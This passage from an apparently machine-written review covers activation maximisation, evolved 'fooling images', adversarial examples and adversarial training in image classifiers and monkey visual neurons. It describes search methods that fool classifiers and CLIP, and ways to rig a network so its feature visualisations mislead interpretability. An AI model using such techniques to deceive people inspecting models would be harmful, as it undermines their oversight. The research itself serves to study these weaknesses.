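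The effect was also small for whole pictures. On a similarity scale derived from a late layer of ResNet50, the two final pictures averaged 0.414 for the same site and 0.397 for different sites, with a standard deviation of about 0.08 across pairs. If the values follow a bell curve, a random same-site pair would be more alike than a random different-site pair only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A single pair of pictures is therefore not enough to tell whether the same site produced both.

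Wang and Ponce favour the local explanation. On average, the two pictures tend to have something in common, but the averages would look the same if some sites responded to one shared feature and others had unrelated preferences. Most of the recordings also combined several neurons, so two pictures with nothing in common might reflect two neighbouring cells. Wang and Ponce found that pictures resembled each other more when they produced firing with a similar time course, and they accept that unrelated preferences may still play a role at certain moments in the response.

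A more direct test would show the shared patch alone and then each picture without it. The experiments that presented quarters of illusory faces one at a time did something similar, and their results support the local explanation, at least for face-selective sites.

### Classifier units do better with DeePSim

Wang and Ponce also ran paired searches on units of image classifiers, ten times with each generator. DeePSim's pictures reached higher activations than BigGAN's in every layer, though the gap was narrower in the output layer, where each unit stands for a category of object. Following gradients instead of evolving the pictures gave the same result, so the evolutionary algorithm was not the cause.

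The researchers attribute this to texture bias, a tendency of classifiers to recognise objects by surface patterns more than by shape. They conclude that the classifiers they tested don't match posterior IT, where objects worked as well as textures. But Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute that classifiers have this bias. They removed one kind of information at a time from photographs and measured how much of its accuracy a standard ResNet50 kept. It kept 80% when they smoothed away the texture, and 83% when they cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. With a 6-by-6 grid, which also breaks up small shapes, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%.

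On this account, classifier units depend heavily on small shapes. DeePSim can draw these freely, whereas BigGAN has to fit them into a plausible object, so DeePSim could produce higher activations even if the units have no special preference for texture.

DeePSim may also do better because it can produce a wider range of images. Wang and Ponce reject this explanation for neurons because a generator that was easier to steer should have done better in every brain area, and DeePSim did not do better in posterior IT. Their argument doesn't apply to classifiers, where DeePSim did better everywhere, and it isn't conclusive for neurons. In deeper classifier layers, DeePSim's images took longer to overtake BigGAN's, so some posterior IT sessions may have ended before that happened. The researchers stopped when firing levelled off, but slow progress can look like a plateau in a noisy recording.

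DeePSim is the better generator for reaching a high relative activation in an AI model, but its pictures look much less like photographs. The extra activation may therefore reveal less about how the unit responds to ordinary inputs.

### Checking that the search reached a peak

A search that stops too early returns a picture that falls short of what the unit prefers. To check for this, Wang and Ponce measured responses around the end point of the BigGAN search. From the final vector z*, they moved both ways along a line and recorded

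r(α) = f(G(z* + αv))

where v is the direction of the line and α is the distance along it. They used 10 to 20 directions at right angles to one another, and chose the distances so that pictures along different lines changed by comparable amounts. If z* is at a peak, firing should fall on both sides, which gives a bell-shaped curve centred on z*. If the search stopped partway up a slope, firing should keep rising on one side, which gives a ramp.

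They ran this test 55 times, in four monkeys. After searches that had raised firing strongly, 52% of the directions had a significant effect, and of those curves, 52% were bell-shaped and 12% were ramps. After weaker searches, 24% of the directions had a significant effect, with 25% bell-shaped curves and 36% ramps. The stronger searches had therefore often ended near a peak, while many of the weaker ones had not. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream*, had already found smooth, bell-shaped curves around pictures evolved with DeePSim.

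The test needs no gradients from the unit, so an outsider could apply it to any unit whose score they can read. However, it can confirm only a local peak among the images the generator can produce.

These curves can be consistent with the theorem that DiMattina and Zhang describe, which rules out isolated peaks in certain networks, because a generator's pictures form a curved surface within the space of all possible images. A response that keeps rising through that larger space can still have a highest point on the surface, just as a ball has a highest point even though there is space above it. The location of the peak would then depend partly on the generator.

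### Diffusion models

Many current image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, often following a text prompt. Wang and Ponce recommend these models for future experiments on neurons. Researchers already use them to visualise units in artificial networks, mostly using gradients.

*DEXTER* adjusts a prompt for Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, until the generated images activate a chosen classifier unit. A language model fills in the missing words of the prompt, Stable Diffusion generates an image from it, and the classifier scores the image. The method sends gradients back through all three models, so it requires the classifier's weights.

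In one test, researchers generated 100 pictures for each of 30 ImageNet classes and measured how often the pictures activated the right class. For 15 classes with features that are part of the object, the optimised prompts scored 87.9 and the class name alone scored 86.4. For the other 15, with incidental features such as a typical background, the scores were 63.0 and 43.1. Stable Diffusion can already draw most objects from their names, so the search helps mainly when the classifier relies on something other than the object. Those are also the cases where one would look for a hidden feature. In one classifier, for example, none of the five strongest features for "dog sled" included a sled.

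To check whether the starting words or the generator determined the result, the team also started some searches with misleading words, such as "lion" for the tiger class. These searches still recovered features of the correct class, so the starting prompt is less likely to explain the pictures, but every search used Stable Diffusion.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, studied units inside Stable Diffusion itself. Their method, latent visualisation by optimisation, uses gradients to adjust the compressed image that the model works on, then decodes it into a picture. The target is either one channel of a layer or one sparse autoencoder latent. When they started from random noise, the pictures stayed noise-like in every case they tried, so they started instead from an image that the model had produced while they amplified the target.

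One channel's activation reached 14.3, against a normal range of 3 to 5, but the picture mixed eyes, paws, feathers and fur. Szokalski and Modrzejewski call such results adversarial maxima. The latents gave clearer pictures. The picture for one latent showed coloured strokes running from the top left to the bottom right, and its activation reached 10.6, while ordinary images reached at most 3 to 4. The dataset images that activated it most shared a diagonal layout but no object or texture, and the layout is hard to notice without the synthesised picture.

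A diagonal layout is a plausible hidden feature, with a relative activation of about 3. The starting image doesn't explain it, because the images made by amplifying the latent had no consistent diagonal structure. But the researchers judged the pictures by eye and chose settings partly for better-looking results. They also did not report testing whether new pictures with a diagonal layout activate the latent more than similar pictures without one.

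An outsider who can't compute gradients has fewer options. The prompt search by Carnemolla and colleagues needs only a classifier's probability. Jajal, Thiruvathukal and colleagues (*Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Evolutionary Algorithms*, 2025) instead evolve the random noise that a diffusion model starts from. They scored images on properties such as how much people would like them, but a unit's activation could serve as the score. They warn that the search can drift towards noise vectors unlike those used in training, which produce poor images. Random noise vectors with many numbers nearly all have about the same length, so a search that changes the length soon produces vectors unlike those the model was trained on. A genetic algorithm can avoid this by only swapping numbers between parents or rearranging them.

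*MindPilot* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) combined a genetic algorithm with a diffusion model to produce pictures that evoke a target pattern in EEG, a recording of electrical activity from the scalp. The method uses gradients from a simple model fitted to earlier scores, rather than from the brain. Many of the tests used a network that predicts EEG in place of a person. Predictions from the best such network had a correlation of 0.34 with real EEG.

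Other methods for the human brain also rely on predictions. *Brain Diffusion for Visual Exploration* (2023) introduced BrainDiVE, which uses gradients from a model fitted to brain scans to guide a diffusion model as it removes noise. When *Transformer brain encoders explain human high-level visual responses* (2025) applied BrainDiVE with a different brain model, the pictures showed the categories that earlier studies had linked to each region. *NeuroVolve* (2025) adjusts a diffusion model's conditioning vectors to reach chosen levels of predicted activity. For each of seven brain regions, Zhao and Wang generated pictures that were better than an earlier method's at lowering predicted activity. Nobody in that study viewed the pictures in a scanner, so the predicted decreases may result from errors in the model.

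### Realistic pictures as weak evidence

With a diffusion model, a picture can look convincing whatever the unit responds to. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024) explains the problem for a related task, reconstructing what a person saw from a brain recording. Let T mean that a reconstruction is faithful and R that it looks realistic. By Bayes' rule,

P(T | R) = P(R | T) × P(T) / P(R)

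*Phantom Evidence* (2026) argues that realism can't separate genuine reconstructions from spurious ones, because the generator guarantees it. Suppose, for example, that 20% of reconstructions are faithful, and that the faithful ones always look realistic. If only 25% of all reconstructions look realistic, a realistic one has an 80% chance of being faithful. If the generator makes every reconstruction realistic, that chance falls to 20%, the same as for a reconstruction no one has looked at. The same reasoning applies to a picture from activation maximisation.

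Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) argue in *VITAL* that a generator makes it unclear which parts of a picture come from the network under study. Their method instead uses gradients, without a generator, to make an image whose internal activations are distributed like those of real photographs. For a unit inside the network, the references are patches of photographs that already activate it strongly, so the method tends to rediscover what browsing photographs has already found.

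### Agreement between generators

Wang and Ponce recommend using several generators, which guards against mistaking a generator's bias for a unit's preference. If a curved edge appears in pictures from both DeePSim and BigGAN, a quirk of one generator is unlikely to be the cause. For instance, the patch that mode collapse produced in the first XDream experiments would be unlikely to appear in BigGAN's pictures.

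DeePSim and BigGAN both learned from ImageNet, so both may tend to produce animal faces, and their pictures for the same unit could look alike for that reason alone. Pictures for different units provide a baseline, because such shared tendencies make them look alike too. The evidence about a unit is the similarity between its own two pictures beyond this baseline, which Wang and Ponce measured.

In their searches on classifier units, pictures evolved for the same unit were most alike when they came from the same generator and less alike when they came from different ones. Pictures from different generators for different units were the least alike. Some of the agreement between repeated runs with one generator therefore comes from the generator, so such runs are not enough to show what a unit responds to. This applies to the three similar pictures that Ponce and colleagues evolved for the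 neuron Ri-10, which all came from DeePSim.

Different results from two generators are harder to interpret. One generator may be unable to produce the feature, as probably happened with BigGAN in V1, so the pictures should be compared only if both searches raised the activation substantially. In that case, different pictures may mean that the unit responds strongly to several features, or that the searches ended at different local peaks.

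If searches with two different generators find the same pattern, their agreement can rule out an artefact of the generator. Both searches may still find a meaningless pattern if the classifier unit responds strongly to it and both generators can draw it. Showing that the pattern matters for ordinary inputs requires testing the unit on photographs with and without it.

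## Evolved images that fool classifiers

Classifier units often respond strongly to patterns that look meaningless to people, and evolutionary search finds such patterns easily. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune showed this in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), five years before XDream. They evolved pictures to raise a classifier's confidence, the probability it assigns to a label, and hoped the results would be recognisable. Most were not, yet the classifiers labelled many of them with near certainty, and the researchers called these "fooling images".

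### Static, stripes and rows of buttons

The search kept the best picture found so far for each label. In each round it picked one of these pictures at random, changed it slightly and ran the classifier on the result. If the new picture scored higher than the current best for any label, it replaced it. A picture evolved for one kind of lizard could therefore become the starting point for another kind.

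Nguyen and colleagues represented the pictures in two ways. One was a list of pixel values, starting from random noise. The other was a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. With a CPPN, the search altered the network instead of the pixels. Some of the functions inside a CPPN are waves and bell curves, so its pictures tend to contain repetition and symmetry. CPPNs can also draw recognisable objects. On the website Picbreeder, people had evolved CPPN pictures by choosing the ones they liked, and an ImageNet classifier's top label often fitted the name the person had given the picture.

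| Classifier | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (handwritten digits) | Pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (handwritten digits) | CPPN | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | Pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | CPPN | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The pixel search failed for most ImageNet labels, but it reached at least 99% confidence for 45 of the 1,000. The median confidence for CPPN images was about as high as AlexNet's confidence for real photographs. Confidence was lowest for cats and dogs, possibly because ImageNet has many breeds and AlexNet divides its confidence among similar ones.

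The pixel pictures look like television static, but the CPPN pictures are more informative. Those that LeNet labelled "1" tended to have vertical bars, and those it labelled "2" a horizontal bar in the lower half. Among the ImageNet pictures, the one labelled "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, the "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. A viewer would not guess the label from the picture, but could often see the resemblance after being told it.

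Many of these images repeat one motif. When the researchers erased some of the copies, the classifier's confidence often fell slightly. They concluded that the classifier had learned the parts and textures of objects more than their overall structure. ResNet50's high accuracy on coarsely shuffled photographs is consistent with this conclusion.

### Retraining on the fooling images

Training LeNet to recognize fooling images did not make it harder to fool. Nguyen and colleagues added an eleventh label for these images, trained the network on 6,000 of them and ran the search again. The search found new images that fooled LeNet with 99.99% confidence. The researchers repeated this for 15 rounds, until fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, without any improvement.

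Retraining worked better on ImageNet. After the network was retrained with 9,000 CPPN pictures under a 1,001st label, a new search reached a median confidence of 11.7%, down from 88.1%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder pictures under the new label. It had learned to detect the look of CPPN pictures rather than the absence of a recognisable object.

*SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated these experiments with AlexNet, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16, and added a much simpler search. The search starts from a black picture, changes one colour value of one random pixel at a time, and keeps the change if confidence rises. After 50,000 tries per label, median confidence was 96.9% for AlexNet, 98.0% for ResNet-50 and 99.6% for ViT-B/16, with less than 4% of the picture altered.

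Retraining hardly helped against this search, which reached at least 97% on all three retrained networks when given three times as many tries. Retraining also helped less against CPPN pictures than it had in 2014, lowering AlexNet's median confidence only from 90.8% to 84.0%. This is probably because Gupta and colleagues retrained only the last layer and left the features beneath it unchanged. Their result is therefore weak evidence against retraining a whole network.

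Newer models have the same weakness. *SPOOK* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) applied nearly the same search to OpenCLIP, which matches pictures with text, and DINOv3, which learns from pictures alone. Both models turn a picture into a vector, and the search scored each picture by how closely its vector matched a target. Starting from a white picture and changing about 0.3% of its values, the search made OpenCLIP rank the intended caption first among 1,000 in 94.1% of cases. The average match score was 0.33, compared with 0.27 for real photographs of the named object. For DINOv3, the intended class came first in 85.8% of cases. To a person, the pictures look blank except for a few coloured dots.

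### Why there are so many of them

An ImageNet classifier has to divide its confidence among 1,000 labels for every possible picture, with no label for "none of these". It is trained on photographs, which are a minute fraction of the pictures it could receive, so the region it assigns to a label can be far larger than the region that photographs of that object occupy. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a picture inside the larger region and far from the border with any other label gets high confidence even if it resembles nothing in the training set.

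The number of input values also matters. Suppose a label's raw score is a weighted sum of the 150,528 values in a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, that each value lies between 0 and 1, and that every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. If we change every value by 0.01 in a random direction, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.04. If every change goes in the direction of its weight, the score rises by

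150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 15

With the other scores fixed, that multiplies the odds of the label by more than three million. In a picture with only 100 values, the same procedure would raise the score by 0.01. Real classifiers can behave much like weighted sums when the changes to the picture are small. A search has no access to the weights, but it can accumulate many small changes that each raise the score.

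### What a generator's prior can prevent

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, express the problem as a product of two probabilities:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x)

The classifier's confidence in label y for image x is p(y | x). The probability of the image itself is p(x), which is high for natural-looking images and close to zero for static. A search for fooling images maximises p(y | x) and ignores p(x). Adding an image prior restores p(x).

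Early priors were simple rules, such as a penalty for sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues note that these rules removed the noise but often left fragments of bell pepper scattered over the picture. A generator restricts the search more tightly than such rules do.

That protection depends on the generator. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (2023) describes using CMA-ES to search for images that CLIP, the model that OpenCLIP reproduces, matches with many different captions, although people see nothing relevant in them. The search ran in the latent space of Stable Diffusion's decoder, the part that turns a compressed image into pixels. Without the denoising steps, the decoder is a weak prior because it is designed to reproduce whatever the compressed image contains. A stricter generator would exclude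 more of these images, but not natural-looking ones that activate a unit for an irrelevant reason.

### The case for calling them artefacts

If a classifier's response to strange pictures is separate from its response to photographs, an evolved image tells us nothing about the latter. The unit that Geirhos and colleagues built to respond to feathers in photographs and to yield doughnuts under activation maximisation shows how complete the separation can be. Its wiring is simple. Let F be the activation of an ordinary feather unit, D that of a doughnut unit, and E the output of a detector that gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthesised image. With a very large constant k, the circuit amounts to

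A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E))

The first term is zero for a photograph, so A equals F, and the second term is zero for a synthesised image, so A equals D. The detector was right 99.49% of the time, partly because the search started from noise and never produced anything like a photograph.

A second construction needs no detector. The researchers added an extra component to each of the 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 and set its threshold so high that no training photograph could activate it. Synthesised images excite units far more than photographs do, so they crossed the threshold, and the extra component then dominated the search. The search produced nearly the same picture for all 512 units, while the network's accuracy on photographs did not change. This bears directly on super stimuli, because a relative activation above 1 describes the unit in a range that ordinary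 inputs never reach, which is exactly where such a component can operate.

Most networks are not sabotaged like these. Geirhos and colleagues studied an ordinary Inception-V1 by comparing the activations that different images produce in each layer. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. In the first two-thirds of the layers, a synthesised image of a class was about as unlike photographs of that class as photographs of other classes were. Similarity rose only in the last third. Some difference in early layers is harmless, since a drawing of a cat also has different edges and textures from a photograph. The mismatch in the middle layers is harder to dismiss, because those layers are supposed to respond to parts of objects.

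Their theorem concerns what anyone could predict from a perfect search. Suppose we know the inputs that give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and both of those values. Without further knowledge, the safest prediction for any other input is the value halfway between, which can be wrong by up to

(f_max − f_min) / 2

Geirhos and colleagues proved that no method of interpreting the two inputs can guarantee a smaller error. For any unit, there is another possible unit that has the same two extremes but behaves differently enough on other inputs to defeat the method. We can't even be sure if a new input will give an activation closer to the maximum or the minimum. The result holds for neural networks in general, and even for functions that only increase with their inputs. Guarantees are possible only under very restrictive assumptions, such as the function being a straight line with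 a single input.

The theorem covers only the worst case, so evolved images may still usually be informative. In the monkey experiments, photographs resembling an evolved picture excited the neuron more than other photographs did, which is evidence that evolved images are sometimes informative. But the theorem means that the evidence has to come from such tests. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthesised images together with dataset examples, and only to explore, not to confirm. Dataset examples don't protect against a dishonest developer, however. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) describes a way to alter a model so that both its synthesised images and its top natural images mislead.

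### The case for calling them features

Adversarial examples are photographs with small, deliberately chosen changes, usually too faint to notice, that make a classifier give the wrong label. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that these changes consist of patterns that people don't see but that do predict the label in ordinary photographs. Many researchers had regarded the errors as flaws caused by too little training data or by the geometry of high-dimensional spaces.

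They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, and f scaled to average zero, a feature is useful if

E[y · f(x)] > 0

meaning that it tends to agree with the correct label. It is robust if it remains useful after an adversary has made the worst permitted small change to each picture. "Has ears" is both. A faint texture that is slightly more common in photographs of cats is useful but not robust, because a tiny change can remove or reverse it. Ordinary training rewards both kinds, since nothing in it favours features that people can see.

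The main experiment tests whether the invisible patterns are enough to learn from.

1. Take a photograph, say of a dog, and choose a new label, say "cat".
2. Add a small crafted change that makes an ordinary classifier answer "cat". To a person, the picture still shows a dog.
3. Store the picture under the label "cat", and do the same for the rest of the training set.
4. Train a new classifier on this set, which to a person looks entirely mislabelled.
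5. Test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

The test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Training set | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| New labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Same new label for every picture in a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

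The last row is the most convincing. If every dog is labeled "cat", a network that learns from the features people see will call real dogs cats. The 43.7% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing, must therefore come from the crafted patterns. Gabriel Goh found in a follow-up that, with random labels, a little of the accuracy may come from visible features.

On this view, a prior makes an image easier to read partly by hiding features the network uses. Ilyas and colleagues state this about methods that impose priors on explanations. A generator can likewise hide a faint texture that the classifier depends on.

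The experiment doesn't show that all crafted patterns are features. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network could not learn to classify photographs, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that such cases exist. Ilyas and colleagues also studied small changes to photographs, whereas a fooling image may be very different from any photograph. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) accepts their conclusion that these features help to predict labels for natural data, even if they seem strange to us.

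### Real features in unnatural combinations

A more recent explanation takes something from both sides. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, start from the idea that networks store more features than they have dimensions. The features' directions then cannot all be at right angles, so activating one slightly activates others. If feature i has activation aᵢ and direction vᵢ, the false activation of feature j is

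Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all i other than j

Suppose 200 features each overlap with the "dog" feature by 0.05. A photograph that fully activates three of them adds 0.15 to "dog", and the network can learn a threshold above that. A crafted input that activates all 200 at a tenth of full strength adds 1.0, as much as a real dog would. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives a similar account, in which an attacker combines features in ways that natural data never does.

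Gorton and Lewis tested this on small networks that squeeze 100 features into 20 units. Networks that packed in more features were generally easier to attack. In a ResNet18, a strong attack raised the average number of active sparse autoencoder latents in the last stage from 126 to 351. A weaker, one-step attack raised it only to 128, so a normal count doesn't prove that an input is harmless. They couldn't vary the overlap between features in a real network, so they can't say how much of this vulnerability it explains.

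This would explain the relabelling result, since the crafted patterns would be mixtures of individually useful features. An evolved image could then consist of real features and still give a false impression of what the unit responds to.

### Adversarial training and monkey neurons

Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small crafted changes. Ordinary training minimises the average error L(x, y). Adversarial training minimises

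E[max L(x + δ, y)]

where the maximum is over all permitted small changes δ. In practice, the trainer repeatedly attacks the network and trains it on the results. This discourages the network from using any pattern that a small change could reverse, including patterns that predict the label well, so accuracy on ordinary photographs usually drops. In return, the network's units tend to match concepts that people can name. In the small networks, adversarial training also reduced the number of features they packed in. But the permitted changes all start from training pictures, so the training offers no direct protection against a picture evolved from noise.

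In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested the common assumption that the brain is much more robust than any of these networks. They fitted an artificial network to recordings from 21 sites in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex and used its gradients to craft small changes to photographs. They then showed the altered photographs to the monkey and refitted the network with the new responses. They repeated this over six days, and the changes had more effect as the fit improved.

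For changes of the same size, units in an ordinary ResNet50 were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey sites, while units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the sites. The sites' measured sensitivity is a minimum, because a better model of the neurons would have found more effective changes. The smallest changes tested were smaller than turning one pixel from black to white, and people detected them 51% of the time (guessing would give 50%).

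Larger changes reversed the sites' apparent preferences. The team altered photographs from the category that excited a site least, such as dogs, to increase firing. With changes that would average under 3% of the brightness range in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, firing reached 310 spikes per second, compared with an average of 216 for photographs from the site's favourite category. Guo and colleagues call the altered pictures super stimuli, but the 216 is not the response to the best photograph in the favourite category. The altered pictures usually did not look like the favourite category.

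So a picture that looks wrong to people can strongly activate a neuron in a working visual system, much as pictures unlike faces can activate face neurons. Monkeys recognise objects well with such neurons, which suggests that other neurons correct the errors or that monkeys' vision is less robust than we think. Guo and colleagues do not rule out either explanation. Either way, strong activation by an odd picture does not indicate a flaw specific to artificial networks.

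### Testing a particular image

Only some crafted patterns predict labels in photographs, so we have to test whether an evolved image contains one that does. A first control is to make the same amount of change at random. When Gupta and colleagues scattered the same number of dots randomly on a white picture, the target label ranked near the middle of the 1,000. The search had therefore found something specific, but it could be either a feature or an artefact.

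Testing the image on other models separates the two better. If a pattern predicts the label in photographs, networks trained separately on similar photographs have probably learned it too. Nguyen and colleagues evolved pictures for each of two ImageNet networks that differed only in random starting weights, and the two networks gave the same top label to 64% of them. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, agreed on about 19%. Chance agreement would be far lower, so many CPPN pictures contain something that several networks have learned. When dotted pictures made for one version of OpenCLIP were tested on another, the second version ranked the right caption first only 1.1% of the time. These pictures look like artefacts of a single model, though two models can also learn different useful features.

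A stronger test would adapt the relabelling experiment by evolving many images for each label, training a new network on them alone and testing it on photographs. Accuracy above chance would show that the evolved images contain patterns that predict the label. An outsider could run this test on a closed classifier, given enough queries, but it would assess the whole set of images rather than any single image.

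Fragility is a poor guide because, although mild compression or a small crop ruins the dotted pictures, the features that Ilyas and colleagues describe are also fragile by definition. Durability doesn't settle the matter either, since the 2014 ImageNet pictures had to score well on average over ten crops, half of them mirror images. Blending is also ambiguous. When Gupta and colleagues mixed a dotted picture with a photograph of its target, the match often dropped below that of either image alone. They take this as a sign that the two excite the model in different ways, but blends of two images that XDream evolved for the same unit showed a similar dip.

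Researchers with access to internal activations can also check whether the image activates the same middle layers as photographs of the target, and whether it activates an unusual number of features at once. If the image has an identifiable part, such as the grid of buttons, the most direct test is still to compare photographs with and without that part. This is much harder with static, which has no obvious part to add or remove.

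## Whether people can read the images a search finds

Nguyen and colleagues noticed that people could often see why a classifier gave a fooling image its label, but only after learning the label. If people can read evolved images without being told a label, they can use the images to learn what an unlabelled unit responds to.

### Guessing the classifier's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, took 48 of the CPPN pictures evolved to fool AlexNet. They showed 200 people each picture with two labels, the classifier's own and one drawn at random from the other 47 pictures, and asked which label the classifier had chosen. People were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When a new group could choose from all 48 labels, 88% matched the classifier more often than chance.

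Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, object to that last figure. Someone guessing among 48 labels on 48 pictures will match the classifier once on average, so Zhou and Firestone counted people as agreeing with the classifier if they matched it at least twice, and added half of those who matched it exactly once. By this rule, 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing. The average participant matched the classifier on only about 10% of the pictures, and none of the 335 participants in two versions of this experiment matched it on half.

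How often people agreed with the classifier also depended on the other labels they were offered. One picture shows a fluorescent orange curve, which the classifier labels "volcano". Dujmović and colleagues offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives, since all of these could include an orange curve. Across ten pictures with such competing labels, people chose the classifier's label 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. With random alternatives, they chose it 49.8% of the time. People seem to have used colour and shape to rule out implausible labels, without seeing any particular object. The researchers picked the competing labels by eye to make the test hard, but the classifier could also have chosen those labels and was still more than 99% confident in its own.

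In a further experiment, people matched new static-like pictures to their labels no better than chance. Another experiment used 20 pictures that at least nine of ten networks classified the same way. People chose the networks' label slightly less often than chance when the alternatives were plausible. Agreement between separately trained networks is some evidence that a picture contains a real feature, but it does not mean that people can read the picture.

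### Searching for what a unit ignores

A single evolved image doesn't show which of its parts matter to the unit. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, by Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, describes Stretch-and-Squeeze, a gradient-free search for very different images that activate a unit about equally. It needs a reference image x* that strongly activates the unit, either a photograph or an image evolved with XDream. CMA-ES then proposes batches of 50 vectors for a version of XDream's generator, and each resulting image x gets two scores:

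d(x) = ‖r(x) − r(x*)‖

c(x) = |f(x) − f(x*)|

Here f is the unit's activation, and r(x) is a list of numbers that represents the image, either its pixel values or its activations in an earlier layer. The score d measures how much the representation has changed, and c measures how much the unit's activation has changed. To find changes that barely affect the unit, the search makes d as large as possible while keeping c as small as possible. The results are called invariant images. Reversing these aims produces adversarial images, in which a small change to the representation greatly changes the activation.

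The two aims usually conflict. Suppose a batch contains five images.

| Image | Change in representation, d | Change in activation, c |
|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 2 |
| Q | 200 | 6 |
| R | 150 | 9 |
| S | 260 | 15 |
| T | 120 | 20 |

No image is better than P, Q or S on both scores, so these three form the first front, called the Pareto front. R is not in it because Q is better on both scores. Of the remaining two images, R beats T, so R forms the second front and T the third. Within each front, the search for invariant images ranks images by how close their activation is to the reference, closest first. The full order is therefore P, Q, S, R, T. CMA-ES uses the top 30% of this order, or 15 images in a real batch of 50, to choose where to sample next.

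Combining the scores into one, such as d − w × c, would be simpler but would make the result depend on an arbitrary weight, w. S would win with w = 1, Q with w = 10 and P with w = 30.

### How far the images can change

The main test used 77 output units of an adversarially trained ResNet50, with ten runs per unit. The references were images evolved with XDream, and r was the list of pixel values. On average, the invariant images were 271 away from their references. That is further than typical ImageNet photographs are from one another, and two photographs from the same ImageNet category are about 143 apart. An all-black image and an all-white image of this size are 388 apart.

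Despite these changes, the units lost an average of only 34% of their activation. The researchers' most extreme rotations, shifts and changes of size altered the pixels less but reduced activation more. The adversarial images silenced the units at an average distance of just 72.

A one-third loss of activation is too large to say that the units were insensitive to the changes. However, the reference image was evolved to activate its unit as strongly as possible, and most invariant images still activated their units more strongly than 99.9% of photographs did. The invariant images are better described as strong inputs that differ greatly from the reference than as equivalents of it.

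When r is the list of pixel values, the search needs only the unit's score, so an outsider could run it on a closed classifier that returns finely graded scores. Using a hidden layer requires reading some of that layer's activations. Stretch-and-Squeeze found similar images when it used 100 of the 200,704 units in a middle layer. This makes the method promising for brain recordings, which capture only a small share of an area's neurons, but Tausani and colleagues tested it only on artificial networks.

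The layer determines what kind of change the search finds. Stretching the pixels mostly altered brightness and contrast, stretching a middle layer altered texture and colour, and stretching a late layer altered the viewpoint or the number of objects. For units inside the network, which have no labels, Tausani and colleagues compared several invariant images and looked for the part that stayed the same. The comparison often seemed to isolate a feature more clearly than an ordinary XDream image did, but they judged this by eye.

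### Which of these images people recognise

Tausani and colleagues then recruited 25 people online to sort images into 12 categories, such as goldfish, cup and grand piano. Each person classified 540 images. Each image appeared for 50 milliseconds, followed by a burst of coloured noise to stop people from studying the afterimage.

People recognised images that XDream evolved for the adversarially trained network about as well as they recognised photographs. They did much worse with images evolved for a standard ResNet50. The same generator produced both sets, so its style alone can't explain the difference.

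The invariant images in this test started from photographs. Those for the adversarially trained network were easier to recognise overall, but they became harder to recognise as the researchers stretched deeper layers. The standard network's late-layer images were easier to recognise than its other images, so the advantage of adversarial training shrank with depth.

The researchers also gave the images to other networks. Adversarially trained observer networks made judgments that correlated strongly with people's. The table shows their average accuracy, compared with about 8% for guessing.

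| Where the search stretched | Images for the standard network | Images for the adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 22% | 94% |
| Middle layer | 26% | 86% |
| Late layer | 64% | 89% |

Adversarial training limits the effect of small pixel changes, which may be why it helps most when the search stretches pixels. The standard network's opposite trend is harder to explain, and it depends on the method. Metamers are images made to match a photograph's activations in a chosen layer, whereas Stretch-and-Squeeze makes images whose activations in that layer differ from the photograph's as much as possible. For the standard network, late-layer metamers were the hardest to recognise. Standard observer networks classified 31% of them correctly, compared with 78% of the late-layer images from Stretch-and-Squeeze. So we can't conclude in general that a standard network's insensitivity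 to image changes becomes more human-like in its later layers.

A network's training method also matters. Another form of adversarial training limits the largest change to any single pixel value instead of the overall distance. With this method, similarly trained observer networks recognised the late-layer images at least as well as the pixel-level ones. No people took part in that test.

### Predicting what a unit will respond to

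A person can recognise a goldfish in an image evolved for a goldfish unit without knowing how the unit responds to other images. A harder test is to show people images that activate an unfamiliar unit and ask them to predict how it will respond to a new photograph.

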